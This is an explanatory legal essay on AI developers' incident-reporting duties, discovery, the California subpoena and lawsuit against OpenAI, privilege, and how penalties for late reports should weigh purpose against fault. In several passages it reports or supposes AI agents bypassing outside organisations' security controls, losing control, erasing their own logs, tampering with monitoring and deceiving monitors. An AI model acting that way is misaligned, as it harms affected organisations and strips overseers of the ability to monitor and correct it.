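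If that summary is accurate, OpenAI knowingly disobeyed the order but did not necessarily intend to deprive the publishers of evidence. It might have wanted to save engineering work or to protect users' privacy, the reason it gave publicly for opposing the order. The publishers therefore have a stronger argument under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying court orders, than under the part of Rule 37(e) that requires intent to deprive.

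According to the motion, OpenAI also compressed tens of billions of conversations, making them impossible to search. Compressed data is not lost if the company can decompress it, and OpenAI's cost estimates described retrieving and decompressing conversations to create the sample. A judge could make OpenAI pay for that work, but would have little reason to treat the conversations as destroyed.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's conversations show "substantial and systematic" use and copying of their articles. Barring use of the sample is easier to justify, because it would remove any advantage OpenAI gained from the sample being unrepresentative. Treating the copying as proved would come close to assuming that the missing conversations were unfavourable to OpenAI. The 2015 committee wanted courts to make that assumption about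 lost data only if they found intent.

OpenAI's statements about its ability to search its data may be a bigger problem for the company. It told the court in September 2024 that it lacked tools to search its training data efficiently, and in 2025 that it had no way to search large sets of conversations for particular content. The publishers allege that it had already built such tools and had collected 78 million anonymised conversations by June 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI said this collection had been available to the publishers on an inspection computer since April 2025, although the company had been opposing the collection's release. The publishers accept that OpenAI might have produced the collection by accident without realising it. A large developer can plausibly lose track of a dataset in this way, but that would not explain why OpenAI told the court it lacked search tools.

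Wang has sometimes fixed a problem without deciding who was to blame. When OpenAI's witness gave inadequate answers at a deposition, Wang wrote that it was unclear whether the cause was poor preparation, a misunderstanding of the rules or something else. She ordered a second deposition anyway, which produced much of the testimony behind the sanctions motion.

OpenAI called the publishers' claims "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI as deception alleged*). In August it told the court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). It also accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

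In March, Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). No ruling on the July motion had appeared by early December. Yeni Şafak's *Microsoft staff warned of 'astonishing theft' in OpenAI training* reports that Stein was meanwhile considering requests to decide the copyright case without a trial.

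### Other AI developers, and logs that an agent destroys

In a motion filed in February, OpenAI (2026) similarly accused a competitor, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, of destroying relevant communications by using auto-deleting messages. The allegation remains unproven.

Some courts specify in advance how much data a developer must keep. In July, a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and answers from its Claude models in a case about song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Most of these are a random sample, half from before 28 January and half from the eight weeks after it. The order also covers records from that period that contain certain search terms. A precise order makes honest mistakes less likely, and it leaves a company with fewer excuses if it deletes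 the wrong records.

None of these orders deals with an AI agent that destroys evidence on its own. The 2015 committee said that a company might lose evidence despite taking reasonable steps, for example in a malicious software attack, but that courts may need to consider whether the company knew of the risk and guarded against it. A developer whose own agent erased its logs would have a weaker excuse than the victim of an outside attack, especially if earlier agents had tampered with monitoring. But the developer would not have intended to deprive anyone of evidence unless people at the company wanted the logs gone.

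California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is in state court, where the federal rules do not apply. In all but exceptional circumstances, California law bars sanctions for electronic data lost through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system. This rule would help OpenAI if an ordinary deletion schedule had removed old test logs before anyone expected a lawsuit. OpenAI would find it much harder to describe an agent's destruction of its own logs as routine.

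## How do a developer's reporting duties differ from its duties in a lawsuit?

A developer must report a critical safety incident without being asked, often before any outsider knows that something happened. In a lawsuit, it mostly answers requests from an opponent who already knows that something went wrong. An honest omission is therefore harder to notice in safety reporting than in a lawsuit, and usually harder to repair. An investigative subpoena, which a state uses to demand information before any trial, falls between the two.

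The duties also interfere with each other. What a developer tells a safety regulator may later help someone sue it, so its lawyers have a good-faith reason to delay the report.

### The duties side by side

| | Incident report (California and New York) | Investigative subpoena | Discovery in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | The developer discovers an incident or, in New York, learns enough to believe reasonably that one occurred | The attorney general demands information for an investigation | Someone sues, though the duty to keep evidence starts once a lawsuit is foreseeable |
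| Who receives the information | A state office | The attorney general | The other side, often under an order not to share it |
| Must anyone ask? | No | Yes | Usually |
| How relevance is decided | The developer applies the law's definition of an incident | The investigation's subject sets the limits, and a judge settles disputes | The claims and defences set the limits, and a judge settles disputes |
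| Who can spot an omission | Mostly the developer's own staff | Investigators, if they have something to compare the answer with | An opponent who can question witnesses under oath |
| What an omission costs | The authorities' chance to act in time | The investigators' time, and sometimes the chance to stop a continuing danger | A fair decision between the parties |
| What a remedy can repair | The official record, but not the lost time | The official record, but not the lost time | Much of the unfairness, unless the evidence is gone for good |

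Discovery covers far more than incident reporting does. In federal courts it extends to any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. According to the state Court of Appeal's *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), California's test is looser still because it includes material that seems likely to lead to usable evidence. California's emergency office thought that even the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report, but in the state's lawsuit, California can ask OpenAI for every message about the early signs that a team noticed in late May.

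A developer's broad duty to disclose information in a lawsuit doesn't help until someone knows enough to sue. If the developer overlooks an incident that no outsider has seen, there may never be a lawsuit. The California Legislature partly addressed this in SB 53 by letting members of the public and certain employees submit their own reports.

A developer in a lawsuit also gets more help in avoiding honest mistakes. If it doubts that a test record is relevant, it can object, hear the opponent's reasons and get a ruling before it hands the record over. SB 53 has no procedure for getting a ruling on whether an event is a critical safety incident, so the developer has to decide on its own within 15 days, without hearing opposing arguments.

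### What a late report can't get back

If a company in a lawsuit forgets to produce a document, the judge can postpone the trial until the other side has read it. The jury then hears the same evidence it would have heard anyway, and the company can repay the cost of the delay. But nobody can postpone a danger until a late report arrives. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, someone is injured as a result, and the developer's report arrives two months late because it was sent to the wrong address. A court can penalise the developer, but it can't return the two months in which police might have traced the copies. New York's RAISE Act gives this as a reason for the reporting duty, referring to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

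Delay can also harm the organisations that an AI agent has affected. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In some cases its models had bypassed an organisation's security controls or may have made an online service less available. An organisation that learns of a break-in weeks later can't protect anything the agent has already copied, though it can still change its passwords.

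The contrast with lawsuits is limited, however, because courts can't always restore fairness either. They can't recreate a deleted log or the spoiled evidence in Larry Youngblood's case.

A prompt report doesn't protect anyone by itself. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The act doesn't authorise the office to stop a model, and it doesn't require the office to warn possible victims. The public gets only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A report that arrives 20 days late may make no difference if the incident is over and the developer has already fixed its cause.

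A reporting delay therefore matters most when the danger continues and an authority could act to reduce it. The separate 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury covers the clearest cases. A late report on an incident that is over can still keep officials from seeing a pattern across several developers, but that loss is closer to what courts deal with, because the information is still useful when it arrives.

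In a lawsuit, a party that didn't get a document can ask the judge for costs. But people at risk from an unreported incident usually don't know that a report is missing, and neither state's act lets them sue over it.

### California's subpoena to OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

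California law lets the attorney general issue such a subpoena without first suing or asking a judge. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to answer after checking that the state has authority to investigate, the demand is clear enough and the information is reasonably relevant. The state doesn't need proof that anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate merely because it suspects a violation or wants assurance that there isn't one.

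A subpoena can therefore cover incidents that no statute required the developer to report. It can also be broad. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena about advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and its models' tendency to flatter users, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

The state has to know what to ask. California began its inquiry with an attack that OpenAI and Hugging Face had both announced. NPR reported that OpenAI later admitted to more than 80 losses of control, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. An investigator can get such a number by asking about all incidents of a certain kind, without knowing about each one beforehand.

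OpenAI and the state describe the rest of the company's response very differently. On 1 October, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Six weeks later, the California Department of Justice accused it of stonewalling in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

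OpenAI replied that it had "engaged — and will continue to engage — constructively" with the attorney general's office, the Associated Press reports. The reports OpenAI has published since July can contribute to public safety without answering an investigator's questions, so both descriptions could be partly right. To judge between them, a court would need to see what the state asked for, what OpenAI objected to and how long it had to answer.

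A company may give an incomplete answer in good faith because it thinks a question is too broad, needs time to collect its records, or has redacted legal advice and details of security holes. But once the state has asked in writing, the company will find it harder to blame an omission on oversight. A developer that never noticed an incident can honestly leave it out of its answer. If it has counted more than 80 incidents and withholds the details of most of them, it is probably doing so deliberately, though perhaps for a lawful reason.

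Answering a subpoena poorly has milder immediate consequences than failing to file a safety report, at least formally. A large frontier developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 as soon as its report is late, but a company usually risks punishment for a poor subpoena response only if it then disobeys a court order. Now that California has sued, it can also use discovery to question OpenAI's employees under oath.

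### Can a confidential report end up in court?

Someone suing a developer can probably get its incident reports through discovery. SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that law to get one. The exemption doesn't bind someone suing the developer, because under California *Government Code section 7920.200*, the Public Records Act doesn't change litigants' discovery rights.

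In *Marylander*, for example, a former hospital executive who was being sued by a bankruptcy trustee wanted memos that a state agency had sent to the governor's office. The agency argued that the memos were absolutely privileged, partly because the Public Records Act exempted them. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because a litigant has a stronger interest in documents than a member of the public, who can use the Act out of idle curiosity. A judge therefore has to weigh the litigant's need for the documents against the public interest in keeping them confidential.

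An agency might win that argument if an incident report described an unfixed security hole. But this privilege covers only information that a public body holds, according to *Official-information privilege*, a chapter of a guide to California evidence law. The person suing could still ask the developer for its copy. The developer might object that the report contained trade secrets, but judges often respond by ordering the other side to keep the document confidential.

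An opponent in a lawsuit can therefore see evidence that the public cannot. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI asked the court to keep the attacker's full ChatGPT history sealed, arguing that releasing it could harm the Canadian police investigation. British Columbia and the local school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has asked the judge to open the records, and the judge will hear that request on 17 December.

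### Using the report as an admission

American courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered as evidence that they are true, but there is a major exception for statements by the opposing party. A person suing a developer can therefore normally show the jury the developer's own report if it is relevant.

California's and New York's reporting forms both ask why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer that reports a loss of control causing injury has stated in writing that it lost control of the model and that someone was hurt as a result. In a lawsuit, the developer can still tell the jury that the first report was mistaken, and an amended report would support that explanation, but the jury may believe the first version. New York's office must also consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, who can sue.

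Neither act restricts the use of these reports as evidence. But under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the law behind the proposed 72-hour rule on cyberattacks, nobody can use a required report as evidence or obtain it in discovery. The same protection covers drafts written solely to prepare the report, but not records the company created for other reasons. Congress has also kept railways' accident reports out of lawsuits for damages since 1910.

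The 2022 approach would suit AI incidents well. An injured person could still obtain the agent's logs and question the engineers, which would usually provide better evidence than a form filled in within 72 hours. The developer would have less reason to argue over the form's wording. Some victims would lose a useful early account, which would matter more if the logs later disappeared, so the protection should apply only if the developer keeps the underlying records.

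### Who can read the company's own investigation?

After a serious incident, a developer usually investigates, and its lawyers may try to keep the findings out of court, mainly by invoking two legal protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

Neither tool protects the facts themselves, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer may not have to reveal what they told the company's lawyer about an escaped AI agent, but must still answer if asked directly whether the agent escaped.

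*In re Capital One* (2020) shows how a company can lose protection for an investigation. In July 2019 the bank discovered a data breach affecting about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. It hired a law firm the day after confirming the breach, and four days later the firm engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. But Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and it first paid for the work from money set aside for "business critical" expenses.

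Customers suing Capital One asked for Mandiant's report. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia agreed that a lawsuit was likely when Mandiant started work. But Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuit had been likely, and it could not. The judge ordered the bank to hand over the report on confidential terms.

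An AI developer could easily have the same problem. If its frontier AI framework promises an investigation after every escape, the company would have investigated even if no one was likely to sue. Documents that a company prepares because regulations require them also don't count as work product, as the law firm Traub Lieberman notes in its account of the case, so the incident report is very unlikely to qualify.

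A more recent ruling favours companies. The electricity company FirstEnergy began two internal investigations after federal charges in a corruption case. In October 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, protected the resulting documents from disclosure (Heller, Ongun and Laroche, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). The court held that a company doesn't lose privilege by later using its lawyers' findings for business decisions (McGuireWoods, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations*, 2025).

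The two results can be reconciled because Capital One had arranged for much the same investigation before the breach, while FirstEnergy was responding to a specific legal threat. A developer's routine review of its test logs resembles Capital One's investigation, and a special inquiry that its lawyers begin after a subpoena resembles FirstEnergy's. The state court hearing California's case against OpenAI will apply California's own privilege law, and neither ruling binds it.

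### How fear of a lawsuit delays an honest report

The Capital One judge treated the report's wide circulation as evidence that it served business purposes. The bank had given it to regulators, an outside auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) therefore advised companies to consider whether they needed a written report and, if they did, to limit who outside the legal department saw it. After the FirstEnergy ruling, Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* called careful disclosure to the government, including withholding some information, essential to keeping privilege.

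Lawyers may not want to deceive anyone when they limit what engineers write down and who can see a file, but these limits can make a safety report late or incomplete. Suppose an AI developer's lawyers take over an investigation and tell engineers not to write down conclusions. The lawyers see a strange log entry but don't realise that it shows a model deceiving its monitors. An engineer on another team would have recognised it, but isn't allowed to see the file. By the time someone asks that engineer, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may have passed. At Cruise, the paralegal who filed the crash reports didn't know what more than 100 colleagues knew, even though no rule stopped them from telling her.

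Legal caution doesn't extend the 72-hour reporting period, which can start before anyone has written down a conclusion. If that caution limits who sees the information, and staff fail to connect the facts as a result, the company is negligent at most. If its lawyers recognise the incident but let the deadline pass because they fear a lawsuit, the company has knowingly failed to report, even though nobody has lied.

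The published advice shows that lawyers feel this pressure, but it doesn't show how often the pressure delays a report. OpenAI's disclosure procedure allows delays for legal reasons, but that doesn't show that litigation caused any particular delay in 2026.

Developers can avoid much of the conflict by separating the facts from the legal analysis. Engineers can supply the facts for the state's form while lawyers assess the company's liability. The Capital One judge made a similar suggestion, that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. The bank had called such arrangements unworkable because a company would want the investigators who already knew its systems. Two investigations cost more and may reach different conclusions, but companies that train frontier models can afford a second team.

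## Should the penalty follow the purpose of the rule or the fault of the company?

The penalty should depend on both the purpose of the rule and the fault of the company. The purposes of the disclosure laws justify holding a developer liable for an unintentional failure when the duty is clear and the penalty modest, as when a company forgets to publish a required document. Where the duty depends on a vague threshold, or the penalty is large, a developer that took reasonable care should have a defence. Purpose alone also doesn't determine the amount, because these laws have several purposes, and each justifies a different penalty.

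In the earlier example, two developers each filed the same report 40 days late, one because it forgot and the other to protect a product launch. If the penalty follows the purpose of the rule, both pay the same. If it follows fault, the second pays much more and the first may pay nothing.

### What lawmakers said the rules are for

In SB 53, the California Legislature found that timely incident reports are essential for public authorities to learn promptly of emerging dangers and "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". It also found that greater transparency in what developers publish can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Lawmakers made reporting mandatory because some developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent or inadequate to protect the public.

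New York copied most of this, but the New York State Senate's text mentions only monitoring, not assessing or responding. That is odd, because New York allows 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days, and a state that only wants to monitor can wait longer than one that intends to act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also covers the American state laws, nevertheless treats New York's deadline as a way to let authorities respond promptly.

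The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives four aims for reports on high-risk systems: early warning of harmful patterns, clear accountability for providers, timely corrective measures, and public trust. It also defends limiting the duty to serious incidents, because a broader duty would send authorities reports that required no action.

None of these aims is to punish anyone, which supports basing the penalty on the rule's purpose. But both American laws end their findings by stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in building and deploying their models. Although that finding isn't about filing reports, it shows that legislators saw carefulness as one of the laws' purposes, so a court could consider how careful a company was without abandoning those purposes.

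### The case for following the purpose

The simplest argument for following the purpose of the rule is that an emergency office without the report is equally unprepared whether the company withheld it deliberately or by mistake. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brady* that a prosecutor's good faith does not make a trial fairer when evidence has been withheld.

A second argument is that intent is hard to prove inside a large organisation. Cruise's law firm interviewed 88 people and still could not establish whether the company had meant to mislead regulators. Even when the facts are clear, there is sometimes nobody to blame. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man responsible for closing the doors was asleep, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on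 the bridge. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed because English law then required proof that one senior person was personally guilty. The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses the disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and argues for holding companies responsible in their own right, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did together.

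This is a strong argument against requiring intent but a weaker one against requiring negligence. Since *Deutsche Wohnen*, a European authority can establish that a company was negligent without identifying a guilty manager. Proving negligence still takes expertise, because the authority must know what a careful developer would have done. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper on laws that make developers disclose their training data, warns that enforcement would be resource-intensive and that state governments have little expertise in AI. Under strict liability, an official often needs to know only when the company discovered the incident and when it reported it.

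The third argument is that only the company can build the systems that catch incidents. If it must pay a penalty for every missing report, it has a reason to find the cheapest fix, such as a second reviewer or a shared mailbox, and the state doesn't have to work out which fix is best.

Strict liability has two limits as a way to improve detection. First, companies can't detect everything themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, and adds that providers may be unable to detect some harms whose effects are spread thinly. Second, California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so strict liability for a late report encourages prompt filing but doesn't directly encourage better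 detection.

### Where strict liability comes from

American courts developed the idea in cases about "public welfare offences", breaches of rules on matters such as food, traffic and housing. In an early case from 1849, a Connecticut court held that a tavern-keeper could be guilty of selling alcohol to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the customer was one.

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson explained for the US Supreme Court why some offences require no proof of intent. He wrote that many of these offences consist of neglect or inaction, and that they often create a danger without injuring anyone directly. The harm to the public is the same "whatever the intent of the violator". The person responsible can usually prevent the breach with no more care than society might reasonably expect. The penalties are commonly small, and a conviction does little damage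 to the offender's reputation.

A missing incident report fits most of that description. But *Morissette* also shows the limits of that reasoning. While hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan, Morissette took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he sold for $84. He believed that the government had abandoned them, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider that belief. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, because theft is an old and shameful crime that requires a guilty mind even if the statute doesn't mention one.

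Jackson's point about small penalties helps explain the contrast between California and Europe. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, and the state does not have to prove fault. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3% of its turnover, more than fifteen times that share, but only for negligence or intent. Requiring more blame for a larger penalty makes sense, whether or not lawmakers had the old cases in mind. New York's proposed fines of up to $1 million a day would upset that balance if the state still did not have to prove fault, since a report 40 days late could then cost a blameless company $40 million.

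The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Park*. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse, and the next year inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore. Park said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

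In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) upheld the conviction. The law required "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from executives in Park's position, but nothing "objectively impossible", so an executive could defend himself by showing he had been powerless to prevent the violation. The Philadelphia letter counted against Park because he had learned from it that his system of delegation wasn't working. Justice Potter Stewart dissented over the jury instructions but agreed with the majority's standard, which he called "the language of negligence".

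Even this leading case on liability without a guilty mind therefore left room to excuse a defendant who could not have prevented the violation. SB 53 similarly leaves room to excuse a developer that never discovered an incident, but not one whose contractor forgot to send a required test result.

Stewart also stressed that Park faced "a criminal conviction, not a civil forfeiture", so his dissent is of limited use to a company that objects to a civil penalty. *Park* also concerned an executive's personal guilt, whereas the AI laws penalise the company.

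### The case for following fault

People have long thought it unfair to punish someone who is not to blame. Jackson compared the link between punishment and a guilty mind to a child's instinctive "But I didn't mean to". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that excuses matter because they let people control, through their own choices, whether the law will punish them. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution and still misses a report has lost that control, because it could not reasonably have done anything more.

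A defender of strict liability can reply that a civil penalty isn't really punishment. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishment, which expresses condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. A small fine for a late form could be like a parking ticket. But when an attorney general announces that an AI company broke the state's safety law, few people will see the penalty that way, even if the company's only mistake was to send a report to the wrong address.

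The unfairness also matters less for a company than for a hunter who picked up scrap metal. A company can't go to prison or feel ashamed, and a frontier developer has chosen a dangerous and profitable business in which it can budget for occasional penalties. Shareholders who had no part in the failure bear the fine, but they also bear the company's other losses. The fairness objection is strongest when the rule is unclear, because even a rich and careful company can't reliably comply with it.

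Unclear rules are common in this field. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found that most of the reporting provisions it examined failed to define the event that requires a report, the deadline, or both. Only three stated both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Sidhu and colleagues list other questions that researchers haven't settled, such as where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. If an agent deceives its developer's monitors 20 times in a week in the way SB 53 describes, and the developer overlooks all 20, it could owe at most $1 million if they count as one incident, or $20 million if they are counted separately.

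Treating error like concealment also has a practical drawback, because it gives a company little reason to admit a mistake. Suppose a developer realises on day 60 that it forgot to file a report. If it files, it admits a violation, but if it stays silent, it may never pay anything, and the maximum penalty for the missing report is the same if the state finds out. Making the penalty grow with each day of delay would help, without any inquiry into motives, but only if the company thought there was a fair chance of getting caught.

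*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed legal sanctions for "negligent or deliberate misreporting", along with protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. That rule would penalize a developer that forgot to report because it had no proper procedure, but not one that took reasonable care. According to the paper, such sanctions would push companies to set up processes for reporting well, the same benefit that supporters of strict liability hope for.

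### Why someone who cares only about warnings should still care about fault

The two 40-day delays deprived the public of the same warning, but the companies differ in how likely they are to delay again. The forgetful developer will probably report the next incident on time if it fixes its calendar. The executive who hid a report to protect a launch may hide another before the next launch. A regulator who wanted only to receive future reports would therefore have reason to penalise the executive's company more.

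The same reasoning can also count against the careless company. A developer that never reads its logs might deprive the state of a dozen warnings and so do more damage, measured by lost information, than an executive who hides one report. Someone who judges by blame would find it hard to penalise the developer more than the executive, unless the developer's managers knew the risk they were running and were therefore reckless.

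In *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), the criminologists Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite suggested combining the two approaches by judging a company partly on its "reactive fault", meaning how it reacts once it learns that it has broken the law. A developer that finds a forgotten report, files it the same day and repairs its procedure would show little fault, while one that finds the report and still doesn't file it would show a great deal, even if the original mistake was innocent. This test is also easier to apply than trying to establish the original motive, because by the time the company reacts, someone there has usually written something down. It doesn't help with a company that never notices its mistake.

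### The purposes call for different penalties

If the rule is meant to give early warning, the penalty should grow with delay while the danger continues. The simplest way to do this is a fixed daily charge, which California's utilities commission used when it calculated Cruise's penalty at $7,500 a day for 15 days. A fixed charge is crude because a warning about a stolen model is usually more useful on the first day than on the fortieth. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the least severe, and the same reasoning would support higher penalties for late reports of more serious incidents. The need for early warning is also a reason to forgive honest gaps in a first report that arrives on time.

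If the purpose of the rule is public accountability, the fitting response to an omission is a public correction. A company that left a second, higher biology score out of a system card would publish the score and explain when it learned of it and why it was missing. A payment to the state would not inform the public about the model. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties and gives no express power to order a corrected document, though the attorney general might seek such an order under the Unfair Competition Law. Public accountability is also a better reason to penalise a missing test result than a missing incident report, because California keeps individual incident reports confidential.

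A fine may still be appropriate where a company refuses to correct the record or the omission misled many people. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends penalties proportional to the "scope and scale of violations". Under that approach, an omission about a model with a hundred million users would draw a larger penalty than the same omission about a little-used one, even if both companies were equally careless.

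The case for leniency is strongest when a rule's purpose is learning from error, and aviation is the usual example. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the industry's habit of learning collectively from failure inspired databases of AI incidents, which lack aviation's system of investigation. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) suggest an approach to Article 73 similar to the EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation safety events. That regulation combines compulsory reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", in which staff aren't punished for honest mistakes.

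The comparison with aviation is useful, but it doesn't support leniency for developers that fail to report. The aviation regulation generally stops governments from bringing proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they learned of only because someone reported it. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Countries must still set penalties for breaking the regulation itself, including its duty to report. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that reported a break-in by its AI agent from penalties for the careless testing that led to it. A developer that forgot to report the break-in would have a claim to leniency only if it later disclosed its failure to report on time.

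*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53's findings mention, also warned of underreporting. It suggested that reporting systems might work better with safe harbours, which are rules that remove or reduce a penalty if a company meets stated conditions. Lawmakers nevertheless removed the draft bill's 30-day period for correcting a first mistake.

These purposes can also conflict. Aviation reporting systems protect candour by hiding identities, while public accountability depends on knowing which company did what. The Commission's draft guidance lists both early warning and accountability among its aims without ranking them. Sidhu and colleagues treat the purpose of incident reports as an open question, because the answer determines what information a report should contain. The purpose also affects the penalty, so a judge told to "follow the purpose" could reach several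 different answers.

### Liability without fault, with fault deciding the amount

A mixed approach holds a company liable for every breach but sets a higher penalty if the company was more to blame. California's Unfair Competition Law treats misleading business practices this way, and SB 53 would too if the "severity" of a violation includes fault. The approach is attractive because the state can quickly prove that a company missed a deadline, and a forgetful company needn't pay as much as a dishonest one.

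Supporters of liability without fault argued that courts would waste time if they had to examine every defendant's state of mind. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Brian Dickson answered that judges already hear evidence of a defendant's care when they set the sentence, so they might as well hear it when they decide guilt.

The objection is a good one for cases that go to trial, but it overlooks some advantages of separating the two questions. A company may admit a missed deadline at once and argue only about the amount. The breach also gives a regulator a reason to require corrections, whoever was to blame. But liability can harm an innocent company even when the penalty is token. In New York and Illinois, even a blameless first violation triples the maximum penalty for the next one.

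A larger problem is that the mixed approach doesn't settle how much weight fault should have. The table gives three invented decisions on the two reports that arrived 40 days late, all within SB 53's maximum.

| How the judge weighs the case | Company that forgot | Company that hid the report |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly by lost warning | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| By both equally | $200,000 | $700,000 |
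| Mostly by blame | $1,000 | $1 million |

The first judge has nearly adopted the purpose view and the last the fault view, yet each could call the decision a compromise. The choice is even harder to see when a case settles. Nobody outside the Securities and Exchange Commission can tell how much of Intercontinental Exchange's $10 million penalty was for the four-day delay and how much was for the company's record.

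The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also mixed the two approaches, but it set out the balance between them in penalty tiers, so people could dispute the figures before the bill became law. Under the final version, the attorney general and the courts have to strike that balance case by case. A list of factors, like the one in Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, makes their reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't settle what they should do when one factor supports a higher penalty and another supports a lower one.

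### A defence of reasonable care

Canadian law offers another compromise. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company polluted a creek by piling waste within 20 feet of it. A court convicted the company. Prosecutors also charged the city, whose case went through four lower courts before reaching the Supreme Court.

Dickson rejected the choice between requiring a guilty mind and allowing no excuse. For most public welfare offences, prosecutors would have to prove only that the defendant committed the forbidden act. The defendant could then escape conviction by proving that it had probably taken all reasonable care, or had reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent. For a company, the question is whether it had a proper system for preventing the offence and took reasonable steps to make the system work. The Court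 ordered a new trial to determine whether the city had been at fault. (Canadian lawyers confusingly call this rule "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for what American lawyers call strict liability.)

An AI developer whose alerts went to a former employee's mailbox would fail this test, even if everyone involved was honest. A developer whose filing software broke down despite regular tests and a working backup would probably pass. The state would not have to prove intent, and the company, which has the logs and procedures, would have to show that it had been careful. But under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must prove negligence.

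SB 53 already excuses false statements that were honest and reasonable. Lawmakers could also excuse a developer that wrongly but reasonably decides that a model's deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They would not have to excuse a missed publication date, because publishing on time requires little judgement.

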